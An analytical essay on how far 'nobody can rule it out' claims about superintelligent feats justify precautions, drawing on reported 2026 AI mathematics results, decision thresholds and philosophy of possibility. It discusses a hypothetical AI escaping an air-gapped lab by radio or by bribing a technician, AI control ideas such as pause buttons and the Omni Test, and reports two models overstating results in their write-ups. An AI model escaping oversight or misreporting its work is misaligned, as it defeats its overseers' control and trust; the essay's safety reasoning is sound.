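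The most famous of these problems was the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it in November with the company's Claude models. Pagel reports in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026) that Alpöge posted a four-page announcement and a computer-checked proof of 17 million lines. Six weeks earlier, OpenAI had published a weaker result of the same kind. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Tim Santens wrote that he had thought even that weaker result was "complete science fiction". He was recalling an earlier opinion, so we can't tell how firmly he held it.

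Counts of solved problems can mislead. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) calls them a crude measure because the value of each solution is hard to judge. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that a website of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős changed 111 of them from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but people had solved some of these years earlier.

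The number of problems the AI tried and failed to solve also matters. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems that had seen no real progress for at least a decade, and said each cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) noticed that the company didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. Understanding AI guessed that the success rate was probably 1–5% at most.

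When OpenAI released hundreds more results in October, it did give the number of attempts:

| Problems | Number tried | Number solved |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's collection of open problems, by summer 2026 | 50 | 3 |
| First Proof, a test set by mathematicians | 10 | 7, across four AI systems |
| OpenAI's October release | About 4,000 | 372, at least partly |

The First Proof result comes from Johnson, in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, and the October figures come from Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI counted 63% of its 372 results as full solutions, which is about 6% of the problems it tried. This is an extraordinary achievement, but anyone who saw only the successes would greatly overestimate how often the model succeeds. The failures don't show that the other problems are too hard for the model. Leech and colleagues estimate that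 a result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 of computing on average, so the model might solve more of them with a larger budget.

Counterexamples, which can be easier to find than proofs that something is always true, made up only 21% of the October results. djbinder found a similar share among AI results on the 300 most-discussed problems, slightly below the share among human results over the past decade.

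### A conjecture that was itself a doubt

One of the counterexamples shows how an expert's belief that something is impossible can differ from a proof that it is. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with one-unit spacing, most points have four others at that distance. Each pair involves two points, so there are about 2*n* pairs.

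A finer grid gives more pairs. If the spacing is a fifth of a unit, points five steps apart along a row or column are exactly one unit apart. So are points three steps apart one way and four the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². Most points then have 12 others one unit away, which gives about 6*n* pairs. Erdős showed that with finer and finer grids, the number of pairs can grow faster than any fixed multiple of *n*.

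He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. If he was right, then for any exponent above 1, such as 1.01, every arrangement has fewer than *n*<sup>1.01</sup> pairs once *n* is large enough. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by showing that, for some fixed exponent above 1, there are arbitrarily large arrangements that exceed the supposed limit. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* lists the problem among those that AI systems have solved autonomously.

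This case at least has a named person and a date, although Erdős doubted that such arrangements exist, not that an AI could find one. The best proved limit on the number of pairs, some constant times *n*<sup>4/3</sup>, was much weaker than his conjecture. The new arrangements don't break that limit, so someone who had ruled out only what had been proved impossible would have had nothing to retract.

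### Ciphers that nobody had proved secure

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

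There had been earlier signs that AI could do this sort of work. Willison mentions that in July Anthropic spent $100,000 having a Claude model look for weaknesses in cryptography. Anthropic told the model to ignore the easy ones, and it still found some.

People who decline to rule things out had never claimed that most ciphers would be safe from a superintelligence. Much of the internet's security depends on problems that seem hard but that nobody has proved to be hard. For example, multiplying 83 by 97 to get 8,051 is easier than finding 83 and 97 from 8,051. For numbers hundreds of digits long, nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to find the factors. But nobody has proved that there isn't one, and even if someone proved that P differs from NP, a fast method might still exist. The one-time pad is provably secure, but hardly anyone uses it.

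People who estimate how long it would take to break a cipher usually assume that the attacker is limited to known methods. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of the RSA cipher, estimated that factoring a certain 129-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years. Volunteers factored it in 1994 after about eight months, using faster computers and a better method.

The December announcement is only weak evidence that experts are too quick to call things impossible, because cryptographers openly treat the security of these ciphers as an assumption. Since the companies haven't said which algorithms are affected, outsiders can't compare the discovery with earlier statements about those algorithms. The security of the newer standards also rests on unproved assumptions, though they may well be safer.

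### A training method that two models failed to find

AI systems also fail at tasks that humans have done. In October 2026 Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which tested whether two AI models could invent a method that improves AI training as much as one human researchers had recently found. Neither model had seen the human method.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 both failed, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both also overstated their results in their write-ups.

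AI failed at this task in the same autumn that it solved hundreds of mathematical problems. One possible reason is that a computer can check a proof step by step, whereas an AI looking for a training method has to run slow, expensive experiments, and the results can be misleading. If so, the failure may be a better guide than the mathematics to how AI would do at feats that require a laboratory, such as building molecular machines. But this was a single task, so it is weak evidence about AI research in general.

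We can conclude even less about a superintelligence. A version of Leela trained to play without its queen beat a good player soon after titotal's games against Stockfish, though someone who had seen only those games might have thought that no program could. We also cannot use the tests of 2025 and 2026 to estimate how often doubted feats succeed, because people chose the tests for being surprising, important or easy to run.

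Epoch AI also tried two newer models, which did better than the first two but didn't fully solve the task. Both already knew about the human method, so their results don't show whether they could have invented it.

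## What an unexcluded feat justifies in a decision

Suppose a company runs a powerful AI on computers with no network connection. One of its engineers has read about the circuit that worked as a radio although nobody designed it to, and worries that the AI might find a way to transmit a copy of itself by radio. Nobody can rule this out. The company could line the building with metal, which blocks radio waves, for $5 million. If a copy got out, it would cause about $1 billion in damage.

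A precaution that costs *C* and would prevent a loss *L* is worth buying, on average, if the probability of the loss is greater than *C*/*L*. In this case *C* is $5 million and *L* is $1 billion, so the threshold is 0.5%.

An engineer can truthfully say "nobody can rule it out" whether the probability of the escape is 50% or one in a million. At 50%, the average loss is $500 million, so the $5 million lining is a bargain. At one in a million, the average loss is $1,000, and the company would waste nearly all the money it spent on the lining. The engineer's statement alone therefore doesn't give the company a reason to buy it.

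The threshold is higher if the precaution works only some of the time. If four-fifths of the danger comes from other routes, such as the AI bribing a technician, the lining prevents only a fifth of the expected loss, and the threshold rises to 2.5%. The formula also needs the probability of the loss, which is usually lower than the probability that the feat is feasible. If there is a 10% chance that the AI can get out, and a 10% chance that it would try if it could, the chance of an escape is 1%. That is enough to justify a perfect lining, but not one that stops a fifth of escapes. (A company that a $1 billion loss would bankrupt should pay somewhat more than these averages suggest, for the same reason that people insure their houses.)

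### Small but not zero

Statisticians often advise people not to give anything a probability of exactly 0 or 1 unless logic settles it. Dennis Lindley called this Cromwell's rule, because in 1650 Oliver Cromwell begged the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it was mistaken. The reason for the rule is Bayes' theorem, which tells us how to change our minds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the feat is feasible / chance of the evidence if it is not)

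Suppose somebody starts with odds of one in a million that the AI can transmit radio signals, then sees a test result that is a thousand times more likely if it can. Her odds rise to one in a thousand, and a second, independent result of the same strength would bring them to about even. If she had started at zero, her odds would stay there even if she heard the AI broadcasting.

Cromwell's rule requires the probability to be above zero, but not large. Lindley's example was the belief that the Moon is made of green cheese, for which he thought a probability of one in a million was enough.

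The philosopher David Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, argues that most strong claims about the future should start with tiny probabilities. He imagines a "time of carols", in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever, and says he might give it a probability below 10<sup>−100</sup>. People could invent countless competing stories, and since only one can be true, their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so a million of them can't average more than one in a million each.

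This argument works well for complete stories of the future but less well for feats, which usually aren't mutually exclusive. An AI that can send messages by radio might also be able to bribe a technician, and each feat could have a probability of 90%.

### Designing for an AI with no limits

The best use of "nobody can rule it out" is to test an AI's design, which doesn't require estimating how likely the feat is. In Yudkowsky's Omni Test, designers imagine that their AI suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose. If the AI would then do something terrible, the design fails. Yudkowsky thinks such an AI is already flawed, because only ignorance or weakness stops it from hurting people.

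He compares it to a fault in a rocket. If NASA found that a rare alignment of four planets would crash its software and make a rocket's engines explode, people there would see a serious bug, and probably a sign of a more general mistake, even if no such alignment was due for a hundred years.

Programmers might plan to watch an AI and press a pause button if its abilities suddenly grew. This works only if the abilities can't grow faster than people can react. Yudkowsky prefers an AI that stops by itself and waits for approval whenever it gains a new ability. He would also rather give an AI a list of approved kinds of plan than a list of forbidden ones, because nobody can forbid a plan they haven't thought of.

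Suppose a design is safe only if the AI can't perform any of 20 feats, and there is an independent 1% chance that it can perform each one. The chance that it can perform at least one is about 18%. A design that is safe even if the AI can perform all of them avoids this risk, and its designers don't need to know whether 1% was the right figure.

The test is an engineering standard, not a forecast. An engineer who makes lift cables ten times stronger than necessary isn't predicting that the lift will carry ten times its normal load. Yudkowsky calls it reasonable to estimate what an AI can actually do, especially when planning a second line of defence. He suggests first designing an AI that doesn't want to get out, then also putting the hardware in a metal cage. The company in the example would therefore still have to decide whether the lining is worth $5 million.

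A serious objection is that nobody knows how to build a powerful AI that would pass the test. Yudkowsky asks why anyone would write a program that wants to hurt them when they could write different code, but developers train today's AI systems on data and can't just rewrite the part that causes bad behaviour. They also can't run the test, because they have no way to make an AI all-powerful and see what it does.

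The standard could also be too expensive. An AI that stopped for approval every time it learned something new would be slow, and its makers might lose customers to a less careful competitor. If passing the test is expensive, developers have to weigh the expense against the harm the test would prevent, which requires the probabilities that the test was meant to make unnecessary.

These objections are strong if passing the test is a condition for building any AI at all, but much weaker if developers use the test to choose between designs. If two designs cost about the same, the one that relies on fewer guesses about what the AI can't do is usually better.

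### Which possibilities count

Sometimes nobody has a reliable probability for an outcome. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they don't. A planner who faces uncertainty can still list the possible outcomes and prepare for the worst, but has to decide which outcomes to include.

In *What range of future scenarios should climate policy be based on?* (2009), the philosopher Gregor Betz compares two rules for choosing which scenarios to consider. The strict rule allows only outcomes that someone has shown to be possible, while the lenient rule allows any outcome that no one has shown to be impossible. Betz argues that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change preferred the strict rule, and that this rule's severe shortcomings make it unfit for policy advice. He considers the lenient rule sounder, though it has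 limits too.

The strict rule leaves out surprises. Betz's *Underdetermination, Model-ensembles and Surprises* mentions the hope of "foreseeing future ozone-holes". Before 1985, scientists expected industrial chemicals to thin the ozone layer gradually, but nobody had predicted a hole over Antarctica, so a strict list would have omitted it. The lenient rule, however, lets in so much that the list may be useless.

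Betz (2010), in *What's the worst case?*, recommends distinguishing several types of possibility instead. A later post with the same title on the climate scientist Judith Curry's blog, *What’s the worst case?* (2019), explains that he separates outcomes shown to be possible from those that people have described without showing either that they are possible or that they are not. The company's worries can be sorted in this way:

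| Feat | What people have shown | On the strict list? | On the lenient list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software makes a disconnected computer send out a password by radio | Possible | Yes | Yes |
| An AI sends out a copy of itself by radio within a day | Neither | No | Yes |
| An AI sends out a copy of itself faster than light | Impossible, if relativity is correct | No | No |

The first feat is on the strict list because Israeli researchers did something like it in 2014, using a computer's video cable as an aerial. They sent at most about 60 bytes a second. At that speed, a one-terabyte AI would need more than 500 years to send itself out. A faster method might exist, but nobody has found one.

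Betz warns that standard decision rules, such as choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome, may not work with several types of possibility. Without a lining, the worst outcome is a stolen password on the strict list and $1 billion of damage on the lenient list, and the rule doesn't specify which list the company should use.

The precautionary principle, which recommends acting against serious threats before the science is certain, has the same difficulty. Its defenders usually apply it only to realistic threats, so they have to say what counts as realistic. Martin Peterson makes a more basic criticism. He argues that precise versions of the principle conflict with other rules of rational choice (reported in Stewart 2025, *Deep uncertainty and incommensurability*).

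*Epistemic possibilities in climate science* (Katzav, 2023) proposes a moderately strict standard for what counts as possible. Katzav thinks Betz's definition, consistency with everything we know, is too demanding. In 2016, for instance, two researchers used a computer model to argue that Antarctica might raise the sea by more than a metre by 2100. In their account, melting floating ice would expose tall cliffs of ice on land, which could collapse and expose more cliffs behind them. The model contains simplifications known to be false, so its result doesn't show that the collapse is consistent with everything we know. Katzav would count an outcome as possible if nobody knows it to be false and it fits our approximate knowledge of how the system works. Showing that it fits means showing how something like the known processes could bring it about.

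Katzav's standard seems sensible for sea levels, but it may leave out too much when applied to a superintelligence. Drexler's calculations describe how a microscopic factory might work, but not how anyone would get from today's laboratories to the first one, so the factory would probably fail the standard. People who decline to rule out the factory are worried about routes we can't see, and a standard that requires us to describe the route will miss these.

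In *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*, Katzav defends his distrust of probabilities. Around 2010, climate models could simulate a major Atlantic current collapsing this century only with about ten times the fresh water that scientists think caused past collapses. Nobody knew how much this fault affected the models' forecasts, so probabilities calculated from the forecasts would have been unreliable. Corey Dethier replies that simplified models can still be reliable and we should judge them case by case.

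Nobody has even a simplified model of what a superintelligence could do, so any precise probability would deserve less trust than those from climate models. But the company still has to decide whether to buy the lining. If its managers care only about average losses and decide against it, they are acting as if the probability were below the threshold for buying it, even if they never write down a number.

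### The pistol and the war

*Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (Hansson 2005) examines arguments that rely only on what might happen. In one example, a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head, and is about to pull the trigger for fun when someone warns him that it might be loaded. There is no reason to think it is, but he should put it down anyway. This fits the threshold formula, because he loses almost nothing by putting the pistol down and could die if he fires it.

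Most cases are less clear. Somebody might want to stop research on tiny devices that carry drugs around the body, because they might turn out to be poisonous after years of use. But they might also cure diseases better than anything we have. And almost anything we do might lead to social conflict and eventually to war, so that possibility is no reason to prefer one action to another. Hansson therefore proposes two tests:

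- **Alternative effects.** Could the same action just as plausibly have an opposite effect that matters at least as much? Insect-sized flying robots might be used to attack a country, but they might also gather intelligence that prevents a war.
- **Alternative causes.** Is the feared result just as plausible without the action? Nanotechnology might increase inequality, but so might any other useful technology.

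The possible radio escape passes the first test as an argument for the lining, since it is hard to think of a comparable disaster that the lining might cause. It is weaker on the second test, because if the AI could escape just as easily by bribing a technician, the company might pay for the lining and lose $1 billion anyway.

The argument that no one should ever build a superintelligence because it might kill everyone has more trouble passing the first test. A superintelligence might also prevent a disaster that would otherwise kill everyone. To settle the matter, people have to argue about which outcome is more plausible. The tests require comparisons like this one, but not exact probabilities.

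Hansson (2011), in *Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies*, adds that a possibility should be taken more seriously if it is new, has no limits in space or time, or interferes with a complex system. An escaped superintelligence would meet all three conditions. That is a good reason to give studying it priority over studying an ordinary factory fire, but the conditions don't measure how likely it is. Hansson also recommends looking for a decision that people could defend afterwards, however things turn out.

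People can also forget that they are discussing a mere possibility. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, describes sentences that begin with "if" and end as though the thing were certain to happen. In one of his examples, if we could ever stop ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. Nordmann complains that this turns into the claim that anyone who doubts the research is complicit in murder now. He adds that ethical concern is scarce and we shouldn't waste it on incredible futures.

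He is right about the slip, and right that attention is limited. It is harder to decide which futures are not credible. One of his examples was the suggestion that we might have to change criminal law as machines act more independently. Less than twenty years later, people use AI agents to write and run programs, and who is responsible for what the agents do is a practical question.

### Who has to prove what

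People often object that declining to rule things out shifts the burden of proof, so that someone imagines a feat and everyone else has to show that it is impossible.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) disputes the idea that AI will improve itself until it is far more intelligent than any human. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater after 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18. Thorstad says that a claim this extraordinary needs more support than the physical possibility of such growth or a lack of evidence ruling it out.

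He has reasons for starting with a low probability. Discoveries tend to get harder once people have made the easy ones. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. A single bottleneck can also stall progress. If a program spends a tenth of its time on steps that nobody can speed up, making all the others instantaneous makes it only ten times faster.

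Thorstad is right that a prediction needs evidence, but Veedrac did not claim that a superintelligence would succeed, and so does not need evidence that it would. A security manager who says the company needs no lining because the AI can't get out is making a claim that needs evidence too.

How much evidence someone needs also depends on what they ask for. To justify the $5 million lining, the engineer has to make a 0.5% chance of the loss believable. If she wanted the company to spend $500 million, she would have to show that the loss was more likely than not.

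### Whether anything could refute it

A good argument from physics or mathematics can refute the strict form of "we can't exclude this", although critics also object that declining to rule things out can never be proved wrong. For example, the growth of small errors rules out a detailed forecast of next year's weather.

The objection is much stronger against someone who says "it can", as in titotal's example of the gamma-ray burst. Popper pointed out that nobody can refute a claim that something exists somewhere, because there is always another place to look. Such a claim may still be true, and finding a method that works would confirm it. But if no failure would make someone less confident in the claim, her confidence isn't based on evidence.

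### Retreating to what nobody can check

Suppose the engineer first says that the AI will escape through the network, so her colleagues remove the cables. She then says it will use radio, so they shield the building. Finally she says it will find a way that none of them has thought of.

Thorstad calls this kind of retreat from scenarios people can check to vaguer ones they can't "regression to the inscrutable", and he discusses it in the podcast interview *David Thorstad evidence uncertainty and existential risk*. The worry is that danger always seems greatest where nobody can measure it.

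But the engineer may be right to stay worried. Suppose her colleagues have answered 20 of her scenarios and are 95% sure of each answer. If the answers are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one is wrong. Her colleagues are in the same position as Makinson's author, who believes every statement in his book but expects the book to contain a mistake.

Still, the vague scenario is less useful for making decisions. The risk of escape by radio waves is a reason to buy a metal lining, but "a way that none of us has thought of" can justify only precautions that work against many kinds of escape, such as running a weaker AI or designing one that passes the Omni Test.

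### Pascal's mugging

A stranger asks a man for $5 and promises to use magic to save a trillion lives in another universe. The man doesn't believe him but can't rule it out. If he gives the story a probability of one in a billion, his $5 will save 1,000 lives on average. If he lowers the probability, the stranger can promise to save more people. Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007, after Blaise Pascal's argument that the chance of an infinite reward makes it worth believing in God.

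The threshold formula has the weakness that *C*/*L* shrinks towards zero as *L* grows, so if someone can make the loss as large as they like, any probability above zero seems to be enough.

Thorstad accuses some people who worry about the far future of making a similar move, which he calls the "nontrivial probability gambit". When critics ask them for evidence, he says, they reply that even a small probability is enough because so much is at stake. Opponents can answer by inventing a claim that supports the opposite conclusion, just as critics of Pascal imagined a god who punishes believers. Thorstad thinks the only way to resolve this is to argue about which claims are more plausible.

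Richard Yetter-Chappell, whom Thorstad criticises, replied that he had only been explaining how averages work. He thought Thorstad had treated the arguments for a claim as unimportant because they were "inconclusive", although a 1% chance of enormous stakes would matter a great deal. Yetter-Chappell is right about the logic, but someone still has to give a reason for the 1%.

Some thinkers would ignore very small probabilities. Thorstad lists thresholds of about 10<sup>−5</sup> from the Marquis de Condorcet, 10<sup>−6</sup> from Émile Borel and 5 × 10<sup>−16</sup> from Bradley Monton. One problem is that small risks add up. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill observe that driving 500 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, yet nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a seat belt.

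They also suggest that $1 billion of carefully chosen spending would have at least a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe from AI. If that catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive today, the spending would save 80,000 lives on average, at $12,500 each. Most rich countries pay far more than that to save a life. This argument differs from the stranger's offer because it doesn't need trillions of future people, but it is only as reliable as the one-in-100,000 estimate.

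Thorstad replies that such estimates often depend on several doubtful claims. If a case for spending money requires eight independent claims, and each gets a probability of 1% merely because nobody has excluded it, the chance that they are all true is 10<sup>−16</sup>, which is so small that even Monton would ignore it.

### Naming the feat in advance

People who decline to rule things out can avoid much of this by naming particular feats and giving each a probability before anyone knows the result. The engineer might write that if the company gives its AI a week in an unlined room, there is a 3% chance that a receiver outside will pick up a message from the AI. The company can run that test, and if she makes enough such forecasts, her colleagues can calculate her Brier score.

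She doesn't need an exact figure. If she thinks the chance of a $1 billion loss is between 1% and 10%, a lining that would prevent it is worth $5 million anywhere in that range. If her range is 0.1% to 10%, the company should try to narrow it if it can do so cheaply.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a more organised version, which they call dark speculation. People would write and refine detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes, then estimate how likely each one is and how much damage it would do, as insurers do when they set premiums. One aim is to avoid judging future risks only by past experience.

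Carpenter and colleagues warn that analysts have not anticipated many of the risks, so even a long list of scenarios will be incomplete. The company could allow for this by adding an entry for escapes that nobody has thought of. Suppose its engineers give all the routes on their list a combined probability of 2%. If similar lists in the past included only half the security failures that later happened, a reasonable total would be about 4%.
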